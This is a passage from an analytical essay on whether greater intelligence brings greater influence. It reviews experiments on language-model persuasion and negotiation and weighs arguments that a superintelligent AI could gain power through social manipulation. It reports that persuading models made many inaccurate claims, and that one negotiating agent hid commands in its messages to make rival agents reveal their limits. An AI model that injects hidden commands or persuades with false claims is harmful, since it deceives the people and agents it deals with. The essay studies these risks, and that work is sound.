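Someone who reads people well could also gain influence by helping them work together. The economists Ben Weidmann and David Deming designed an experiment, published in 2021, to find out whether some people consistently improve the teams they join. They tested participants alone on several problem-solving tasks, then randomly assigned each participant to a series of teams that did group versions of the tasks.

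Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's result from its members' individual scores and compared the prediction with the actual result. If the prediction is 60 and the team gets 66, the individual scores don't explain the extra six points. As in the round-robin study of negotiators, changing partners helps show who is responsible. If one person's teams keep beating their predictions, that person is probably the reason. Random assignment is essential because people who choose their own teams may pick good partners.

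Some participants, whom Weidmann and Deming call "team players", consistently raised their teams' performance above the prediction. They scored higher on the Eyes Test than other participants but did not differ noticeably in IQ, personality, education or gender. Social skill, which the researchers measured by combining the Eyes Test and the team-player effect, improved team performance about as much as IQ did.

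The lack of a relation with IQ is partly a result of the method. Intelligent people tend to do well on the individual tasks, and the predictions of their teams' performance already account for that. A team player is someone who contributes more than their own problem-solving would suggest, so the comparison leaves out most of the direct benefit of intelligence. Intelligence can therefore still be important in a team, but the experiment shows that people also differ in a second way that matters and that an IQ test does little to identify.

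How team players achieve this is less certain. Weidmann and Deming found some evidence that people tried harder when they had a team player in their group. Getting others to put in more effort is a form of influence that leaders particularly need. But the teams worked together only briefly on problems with clear solutions, and everyone had the same goal. The experiment measured how well the team did, not whose opinion prevailed, so a team player in this sense might be someone who encourages the others and then adopts their ideas.

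## Language models of different capability as persuaders and negotiators

Researchers cannot raise a person's intelligence to see how it affects their influence, so they compare people who also differ in schooling, confidence and experience. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allow a more controlled test. An experimenter can give a small model and a large one the same instructions, assign listeners to them at random, and see which changes more minds. Larger models are somewhat more persuasive in these experiments, but training a model to persuade, or telling it to offer more facts, adds as much persuasiveness as a very large increase in size. When models bargain with each other, a stronger model usually gets better prices than a much weaker one, but among the best models, the stronger one does not reliably get better prices.

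A model's size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that determine its output. Developers set these values in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Larger models usually do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so researchers use size, or the amount of calculation used in pre-training (compute), as a rough measure of capability. This measure is not equivalent to an IQ score, because better post-training can make one model more capable than another of the same size.

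### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, such as immigration and healthcare. They gave the publicly available models the same post-training so that those models differed mainly in size. Each of 25,982 American adults read one message by a model, one by a human researcher, or none, and then stated how much they agreed with the policy.

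A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, *N*:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(*N*)

In a logarithmic relation, multiplying a model's size by a given factor adds the same number of points whatever the starting size. Doubling the size adds 1.26 × ln(2), or 0.87 points. The table shows the gain for several increases in size.

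| Parameters before | Parameters after | Parameters added | Extra change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 7 billion | 0.87 points |
| 70 billion | 77 billion | 7 billion | 0.12 points |
| 7 billion | 70 billion | 63 billion | 2.9 points |
| 70 billion | 700 billion | 630 billion | 2.9 points |

Adding seven billion parameters to a small model improves it about seven times as much as adding them to a model ten times larger. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying a model's size to get the same improvement each time.

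Hackenburg and colleagues predict a limit to how much model size can increase persuasiveness. A logarithmic curve alone does not imply one, because it never stops rising. They base the prediction on task completion, which they scored by whether a message was coherent, stayed on the issue and argued for the right side. Larger models did this more reliably, and once the researchers accounted for it, size no longer had a significant effect. Message length, moral language and emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores for task completion, so they cannot improve further in this way.

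This explanation came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned, but comparisons between individual models support it. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. If they had 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, the formula predicts a lead of 4.7 points. Either the measured lead was much smaller by chance, or the gains from size shrink even faster than the formula implies. A capable model also has few opportunities to use its ability in one message of about 200 words, because it cannot answer objections or find out why the reader disagrees.

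### Conversations and training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the model's assigned position before and after. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

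Larger models were again more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an additional 1.59 points of opinion change. The gain was 1.83 points among models with identical post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the true gain could have been as large as 1.85. Differences in post-training could easily hide an effect of size in this group.

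We can compare other ways of making a model more persuasive with increasing its size by calculating how much extra compute would have the same effect. If multiplying compute by ten adds 1.59 points, a gain of *g* points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*g*/1.59).

| Change | Extra change in opinion | Increase in compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the participant | 0.43 points | 2 times |
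| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points | 28 times |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies | 2.32 points | 29 times |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 points | 160 times |

These multiples are rough. Given the uncertainty in the 1.59 alone, the last one could be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900. All of them also depend on the relation holding for models far larger than any in the experiments.

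The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the newer version's greater persuasiveness to post-training. But post-training can improve a model's reasoning and knowledge as well as its style. The newer version may have been more persuasive partly because it was more capable, in which case comparing models by size understates the effect of capability.

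The third row of the table separates persuasion from general ability more clearly. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, although the model had not become better at reasoning in general. Its effect was then roughly level with that of the older GPT-4o, which was probably trained with about 50 times as much compute. For models that companies had already post-trained, the same method added only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and left less to choose from.

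### The amount of information

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Telling a model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values, or asking about their experiences and listening sympathetically, worked worse than that basic instruction. We might expect a skilled reader of people to excel at those two strategies, so this suggests that social insight was not the main source of the models' success.

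To see why facts helped, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across strategies, each additional claim went with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across experimental conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason it was persuasive.

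The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to use facts, so the experiment shows that the instruction increased persuasion. The number of claims is a less certain cause, since the instruction may also have changed the argument's tone and structure.

### Models against people paid to persuade

Comparing models with human persuaders helps show whether the differences between models are large or small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled early comparisons and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between models and people, which was not statistically significant. The results varied with the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation, but the meta-analysis had few studies for separating these influences.

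People in such experiments may not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid them for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Their first experiment had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. In most cases they could chat with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for an answer the researchers had chosen at random. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker picked that answer.

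Human persuaders got quiz takers to choose the assigned answer 59.9% of the time, and Claude did so 67.5% of the time. A persuader with no influence would succeed about 50% of the time, so Claude's influence was nearly twice as great. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%), where there was less room for improvement. Accuracy was 70% for quiz takers working alone, 62% when a person argued for the wrong answer, and 55% when Claude did.

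A second experiment used another model, DeepSeek v3. It persuaded participants to choose its assigned answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same kinds of question, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek did have a significant advantage when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, which had different participants.

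Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and used longer sentences and more difficult words. When the researchers considered several features together, only the use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive, so they can't be the whole explanation.

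Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. It shrank mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, Claude's success rate with that person was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way after failing to convince someone of a wrong answer. A persuasive but unreliable adviser may therefore lose much of its advantage once listeners can check what it says.

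### Newer models against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human opponents. In four experiments, the first three on British political issues, the models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

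| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then used 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

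The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limiting the AI to human length and speed cut the number of claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12, and it then did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). This suggests that the unrestricted AI beat the debaters by saying more, rather than by choosing better arguments or judging the listener more shrewdly.

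Speed and knowledge are also abilities, and IQ tests measure both to some extent. A shorter limit also leaves less room to use any other ability, so the test does not show that better reasoning is useless. Even the limited AI matched people who had trained for years to win arguments. Extreme words did not explain the AI's advantage in this study, since it used fewer of them than people did. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where listeners want to know which of two answers is right, than in a policy discussion.

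Hackenburg and colleagues also provide a rare estimate of how much people differ as persuaders. After removing chance variation, they put the standard deviation among persuaders of the same class at about 0.7 points. If intelligence correlated .30 with persuasive skill, a persuader with an IQ of 130 would change opinions by only about 0.4 points more than one with an IQ of 100. Differences between classes were larger. The tournament's best performers changed opinions by 2.5 points more than randomly recruited people did, but they also had more practice and better pay.

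In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than those who had discussed an unrelated topic. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 7 pence. The AI was therefore better than the canvassers at changing behavior as well as opinions, though participants had little money at stake.

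### How long the effects last

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments with experts, 2,782 people gave their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

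No one has compared models of different sizes over such a long period. If the effects of large and small models fade at the same rate, and 40% remains after a month, the 1.59-point gain from tenfold compute would shrink to about 0.6 points. Repeated conversations might keep opinions from drifting back, but they would also give people more chances to notice false claims, as the quiz takers did.

All these participants had signed up for paid online studies and agreed to discuss or read about the issue. Many voters would never spend a quarter of an hour debating immigration with a stranger, so a persuader would have to get their attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers using only text, so a friend, a doctor or an experienced politician speaking face to face might do better against the AI. These limits affect the absolute size of the effects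 more than the comparison between models, because random assignment gave each model a similar audience. However, a more capable model could be better at getting attention or earning trust in ways the experiments do not measure.

### Stronger and weaker agents in price negotiations

In negotiation experiments, researchers can measure whether a more capable model takes more from its opponent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain as buyers and sellers over only the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget.

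Stronger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. In a separate comparison of six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, larger models obtained bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers. The researchers also ran a baseline with the strong model DeepSeek-R1 on both sides. Replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered the price by 7% to 14%, while replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised it by only 1% to 2%.

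The percentages come from the 39 negotiations that every pair completed, and they mostly reflect expensive houses, since the average price was about $1.4 million. Some of the weaker models' losses also came from failing to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Among weaker models, part of the benefit of greater capability is doing the task properly, as with the incoherent political messages.

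Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested two more capable models in a market with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and AI agents then did all the bargaining for them. The researchers ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

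For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both differences were statistically significant and sizeable for goods that averaged about $20. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. However, the price comparison covers only items that sold, and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers rather than at bargaining with a given one.

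The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the fairness of each model's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

In both studies the stronger agent took a larger share, whereas the more intelligent people in negotiation experiments created more value but did not keep it. The gap in ability between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 may be much wider than the gap between two business students, and the students, unlike the agents, might want to keep their classmates' goodwill.

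### Negotiations between the best models

Capability less reliably predicts which model gains when the models are closer in ability and come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. The bargaining was integrative because they had to agree on both a quantity and a payment.

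More capable models created more value. The companies' best models achieved 98.9% of the possible profit, compared with 91.0% for their most basic ones. The basic models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best models never did.

The division of the profit depended more on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took on average 70% of the profit with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's models. Since both sides were equally capable, these differences must come from something else, such as how readily each company's models concede when selling. Against other companies' best models, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the profit when selling, while Google's kept 48%.

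Capability still helped within a company's range of models. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the profit and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But the instructions mattered more than capability or company. The researchers told each agent how patient to be, and this accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the share of the gains varied by up to 50 percentage points among leading models. It concludes that success in negotiation depends on a model's strategy and does not follow from its size.

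*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared models with trained students on cases from business school courses. In a negotiation over a job offer, 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the greatest possible joint gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80%, about the same as the older GPT-4.1.

The researchers then added software that prompted each agent to keep track of what the other side wanted and to plan every round. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90% and GPT-5 to 97%. The models had not changed, so Claude had evidently been capable of better deals but had not worked towards them. A person who can understand the other side's interests may similarly fail to ask about them.

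### Instructions with the model held fixed

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to compete by writing instructions for a negotiating agent, and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and only the instructions varied. The competition therefore shows how much results can differ when the model's capability stays the same, but not whether a more capable model would do better.

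Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often, which earned them more points in negotiations over several issues, but they took a smaller share than other agents when they reached a deal. Dominant agents took more in completed deals but created less value with the other side.

The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare thoroughly and reason step by step before negotiating. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it, and its opponents were among the most satisfied. This is only one agent, singled out because it won, but its success suggests that more careful thinking can help a negotiator both create and claim value.

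The agent that claimed the most value was in the bottom 4% for its opponents' satisfaction. It put hidden commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they were willing to offer. This trick would not work on people, so some of the gains that AI agents make from one another may reflect weaknesses that human negotiators do not have.

Negotiations between models and people are better evidence of influence over humans, but there are fewer of them. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5, completing 89 sessions over a property's price and 55 over a job offer. They report that GPT-5 matched or exceeded the human standard. The students were taught how to find trades that benefit both sides just before the job negotiation. Because no weaker models faced the same students, we can't tell from these sessions how much of GPT-5's success came from its greater capability.

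## Whether weak human correlations count against the inference to greater intelligence

Arguments about an AI takeover concern systems that far exceed people in every mental ability, and no such system exists to test. Anyone who uses human evidence to judge these arguments has to extrapolate from small differences in ability to very large ones. This applies both to people who expect intelligence to bring power and to sceptics who point to the low correlations among humans.

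### The steps of the inference

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes social manipulation as skill in modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and using rhetoric. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he calls this a "superpower" only if a system substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so being more persuasive than any one person is not enough.

Broken into steps, the argument runs as follows:

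- The brain produces social skills such as charisma and persuasiveness.
- A machine could have every ability that a brain has, to a much higher degree.
- Much greater social skill would bring much greater influence over people.
- A machine with enough social skill could therefore get people to do what it wanted, including giving it power.

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that charisma depends on the brain. He complains that people say success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". Similarly, when people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money, he replies that humans invented both guns and money, despite starting without claws, armor or venom. As in his book with Soares, he is comparing humans with other animals.

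Bostrom likewise warns against imagining an advanced AI as a brilliant but socially awkward person. He thinks its intelligence might exceed ours as much as an average person's exceeds that of a beetle or a worm. He does not base this comparison on IQ. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, because IQ scores are informative only where we know how they relate to practical outcomes.

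The step from social skill to influence has the least support. If charisma comes from the brain, a machine could presumably be charismatic, but we still wouldn't know how much influence further charisma would bring. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, raises this objection about intelligence in general. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a slight expansion of mental abilities. Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution brought no comparable power. An AI might then be smarter than us only as an elephant is smarter than a mouse, which would not let it rule us.

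### The sceptics' arguments

Barak and Edelman make the most explicit argument from human leaders. They agree that intelligence is more than IQ, but they expect AI's main advantage over people to be the ability to process a lot of information quickly, which IQ scores roughly measure in humans. If this ability were the key to leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They cite figures from Dal Bó's group showing that, among Swedish men, members of parliament scored about 0.7 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and doctors 1.2.

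This standard is too strict. As the estimate for the heads of Sweden's largest companies showed, a modest correlation produces leaders who are clever but seldom brilliant. Even if companies appointed the most suitable man in every 1,000, their leaders' test scores would average three standard deviations above the mean only if suitability and test scores correlated at about .9. The Swedish data therefore rule out the idea that test scores more or less determine who leads, but they are consistent with a modest benefit from intelligence.

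Barak and Edelman could also be right about AI's strengths and still underestimate its influence. Language models have changed more minds than champion debaters could, mainly by supplying more information more quickly. Barak and Edelman expected AI to have this ability, which has proved persuasive in text conversations.

Other sceptical arguments compare AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to other animals. Barak and Edelman mention the difficulty of getting a dog to give up a bone. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. Einstein could have tried to force a cat in, but force does not depend on intelligence. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers who set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s. The emus scattered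 and survived. Gray (2017) replied to the talk point by point for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

The animal examples understate what people can do. A person can get a bone from a dog more easily than another dog could, for instance by offering it something better, and most owners do get their cats into the carrier. Humans also decide where pets live, what they eat and whether they breed. An AI with that kind of control over people would be extremely powerful, even if it sometimes failed to persuade them. People, unlike cats, can also follow an explanation or believe a promise, which gives a persuader many more ways to influence them. Still, the examples do show that understanding another mind doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate.

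Another objection is that persuasion may have a low ceiling. No one can become much better at tic-tac-toe than an ordinary adult, while chess allows enormous differences in skill. Some sceptics think persuasion is closer to tic-tac-toe because people's reactions are unpredictable. They doubt that history offers any clear case of extraordinary persuasive talent. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which may mean they suited the moment. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Lyndon Johnson is a possible counterexample, since biographers credit him with exceptional political skill.

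In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at some tasks, and that humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

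The experiments with expert persuaders are evidence about whether persuasion has a ceiling, but they only partly test this prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human's persuasiveness separately, which gave 318 estimates, with some debaters measured both before and after coaching. The best person changed opinions by 9.9 points and the AI by 13.9, a gap more than five times the standard deviation among human persuaders of the same class. Judging the limits of persuasion by how little people differ would therefore have set the ceiling too low. However, the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed, so there may still be a low ceiling on what a persuader can do with a few short messages.

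Neither result shows whether people can be persuaded to act against their self-interest. Participants give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give small sums to charity voluntarily. In a proper test, researchers would ask people to do something they had good reason to refuse, but they can't ethically make the stakes very high.

Sceptics also question how much of human power comes from individual intelligence. Barak and Edelman argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries, not because he was smarter. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly attributes human success largely to people sharing what they learn. This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison, since no individual brain put anyone on the moon, and an AI more intelligent than any one person might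 still be much weaker than humanity. But an AI that has learned from human writing begins with a large part of the knowledge people have accumulated.

### From a correlation to a forecast

The low correlations among humans seem to show that intelligence adds little to influence, but a correlation depends on how much people differ. Suppose intelligence and influence correlate .20, roughly the figure for leadership. With both in standard deviations, the relation is

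influence = .20 × intelligence + everything else

where everything else, such as extraversion and luck, has a standard deviation of √(1 − .20²), or .98. Now imagine a population in which intelligence varies five times as much, while the slope and everything else stay the same. By the formula for range restriction, the correlation rises from .20 to .71. The more intelligent of two people would then be the more influential 75% of the time, instead of 56%, although each additional IQ point would help exactly as much as before.

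An ability that everyone has equally can't correlate with anything. Almost every adult can use language, so language explains almost none of the differences in who becomes a leader, even though someone without it would find it very hard to lead. Similarly, a low correlation with IQ shows that the differences in intelligence among humans matter little, but intelligence itself may still matter.

The same straight line gives a much less impressive result for an individual. Someone five standard deviations above the mean has an IQ of 175, which about one person in 3.5 million would reach. The line predicts that this person will be

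.20 × 5 = 1

standard deviation above the mean in influence, a level that about one person in six reaches. For the line to predict influence in the top 0.1%, a person would need an IQ of about 325.

The two results follow from the same assumptions and do not conflict. Supporters of the inference could cite the first and sceptics the second, but neither predicts how persuasive a mind outside the human range would be.

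One reason is that the slope could change. The table shows predicted influence, in standard deviations above the mean, under three invented curves. The curves are 0.8 × tanh(*z*/4), 0.2 × *z* and 0.8 × sinh(*z*/4), where *z* is intelligence in standard deviations above the mean. All three have a slope of .20 at average intelligence.

| Shape of the relation | 2 above the mean (IQ 130) | 5 above (IQ 175) | 10 above (IQ 250) | 20 above (IQ 400) |
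|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Straight line | 0.40 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Accelerates | 0.42 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 59 |

At an IQ of 130, the accelerating curve and the one that levels off are almost identical. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 40,000 people, with no measurement error, to have a good chance of telling them apart. The study of managers' ratings had 171 people with complete data. Even accurate human evidence could therefore leave open whether a far more intelligent mind would have slightly more influence than a gifted person or vastly more.

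IQ scores also lose their meaning far above the human range, because they rank people against other people. An IQ of about 195 would already mark the highest scorer among eight billion people, and an IQ of 400 corresponds to no position in any human population. Influence is partly relative too. A group usually has one leader, so how much influence someone gains from extra ability depends on the ability of the other members.

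Finally, the slope describes what accompanies a higher IQ in people, who all have human brains, one body and a childhood among other humans. A machine would differ from them in many respects at once, and it may persuade in a different way. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), humans could persuade a computer program that responded rationally, but OpenAI's o3 model could not. Yet in the paper's most open-ended experiment, o3 persuaded people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. It did so by giving out information, without working out what the listener already knew.

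The low correlations in humans count slightly in the sceptics' favor. If influence depended heavily on general reasoning and kept increasing with it, the most intelligent people would probably have a larger advantage than they do. But this evidence is weak because human intelligence spans a narrow range, and many different curves relating intelligence to influence would fit the data from that range.

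### IQ and the rest of cognition

Supporters can also reply that people differ in mental abilities that IQ tests measure poorly. Skill at reading emotions correlates only about .2 with intelligence, and the people who consistently improved their teams did not have noticeably higher IQs. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* makes the same point about charisma. It accepts that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest, but suggests that politicians may be smarter than they seem, because the mental side of charisma is not what people usually think of as intelligence. Popular YouTubers also compete by thinking, even if their videos are simple.

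An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose social skill correlates .60 with influence but only .20 with IQ, and that IQ helps people gain influence only through social skill. The correlation between IQ and influence would then be

.20 × .60 = .12

A researcher with only IQ scores would conclude that mental ability hardly matters, even though influence would depend heavily on an ability that the brain produces. No one has shown that the real figures follow this pattern. Social skill is hard to measure separately from social success, and ratings of charisma partly reflect how successful the person already is.

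If "intelligence" includes whatever helps a person influence others, then the claim that more intelligence brings more influence is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to perform most human mental tasks and a quantity that can be measured on a single scale. An argument can seem stronger than it is if it uses the first conception to count charisma as part of intelligence, then switches to the second to infer that a more intelligent machine must be more charismatic.

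Testing the claim requires a measure of ability that doesn't depend on who has influence. The claim could mean that improving a system's general reasoning also improves its social skill, or that developers can improve social skill directly, as they do other abilities.

Human correlations are evidence only about whether better reasoning improves social skill. They suggest the benefit is modest in people, although abilities may be linked differently in machines. Patel doubts the benefit will be large in AI. Companies make their systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees little connection between those tasks and power. But he accepts that a digital mind could have the skills and drives of a successful politician. Larger language models are more persuasive, which suggests that general ability improves persuasion somewhat, but training a small model specifically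 for persuasion achieved a gain that would otherwise have required far more computing power.

A clever person can study rhetoric or practise speaking, but can't directly redesign their own brain. Cegłowski uses this limit to argue against runaway self-improvement, pointing out that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best neurosurgeon ever. AI developers are in a better position, because they can retrain a system and keep whichever version performs best.

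Training for persuasion may still be slow compared with training for chess. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to determine who won, but a system that practises persuasion needs data on how people react. Hackenburg and colleagues' training method used more than 56,000 conversations with real participants. Persuading someone to take a serious risk would be much harder to practise without anyone noticing. Simulated listeners would be faster, but a system might learn tricks that work only on the simulation.

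### Limits that do not depend on the speaker

Even a perfect speaker may fail to persuade listeners who don't understand, don't trust the speaker, want something else or hear a better offer. Greater ability overcomes some of these obstacles more easily than others.

Comprehension is the least serious obstacle to simple persuasion, because a speaker who can simplify avoids most of the penalty in Simonton's theory. Simplifying is a mental skill, and a more capable mind should be better at finding an example or comparison that a particular listener will understand. Barak and Edelman point out that scientists took generations to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it.

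Some plans, however, have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser, whose suggestions managers can check, with an AI chief executive whose strategy resembles a queen sacrifice in chess. The only full explanation for the sacrifice might be a huge tree of possible moves and replies. People would have to follow the strategy without understanding it, which Barak and Edelman doubt a company's board would agree to.

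A speaker could give a simpler reason instead, but the listener would then be accepting a substitute for the real argument. A listener could also rely on the speaker's good record without understanding the argument. Patients take medicines whose chemistry they can't follow, and chess players accept a computer's moves because it keeps winning. Companies and governments make fewer comparable decisions, and the results take years to appear, so an AI would earn their trust more slowly.

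Trust can also fall as persuasive skill rises. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. An ordinary speaker can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After hearing a convincing case, the listener should raise the probability that the claim is true to

.80 / (.80 + .40) = 67%

A brilliant speaker might be able to make a convincing case for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, a convincing case from this speaker should raise its probability only from 50% to 51%, because the speaker could probably have made one even if the claim were false. A listener who knows how skilled the speaker is, and has no other reason to trust them, should hardly change their mind.

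Cegłowski, who describes himself as very easy to persuade, similarly advises people to consider who is making an argument as well as its content. In his example, even if visitors in strange robes make a flawless case that a UFO is coming, their behavior is still a good reason not to join them.

Most listeners are less careful than this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only .05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Firm opinions also did little to prevent persuasion. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The researchers also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

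Knowing a subject may not help people resist persuasion much either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people with expertise in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting an AI's persuasion in their subject. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition, resisted somewhat better. Each additional standard deviation of this trait was associated with about 3.9 percentage points less persuasion. Distrust could therefore limit a very capable persuader's influence, but only if people recognize the danger and change how they respond.

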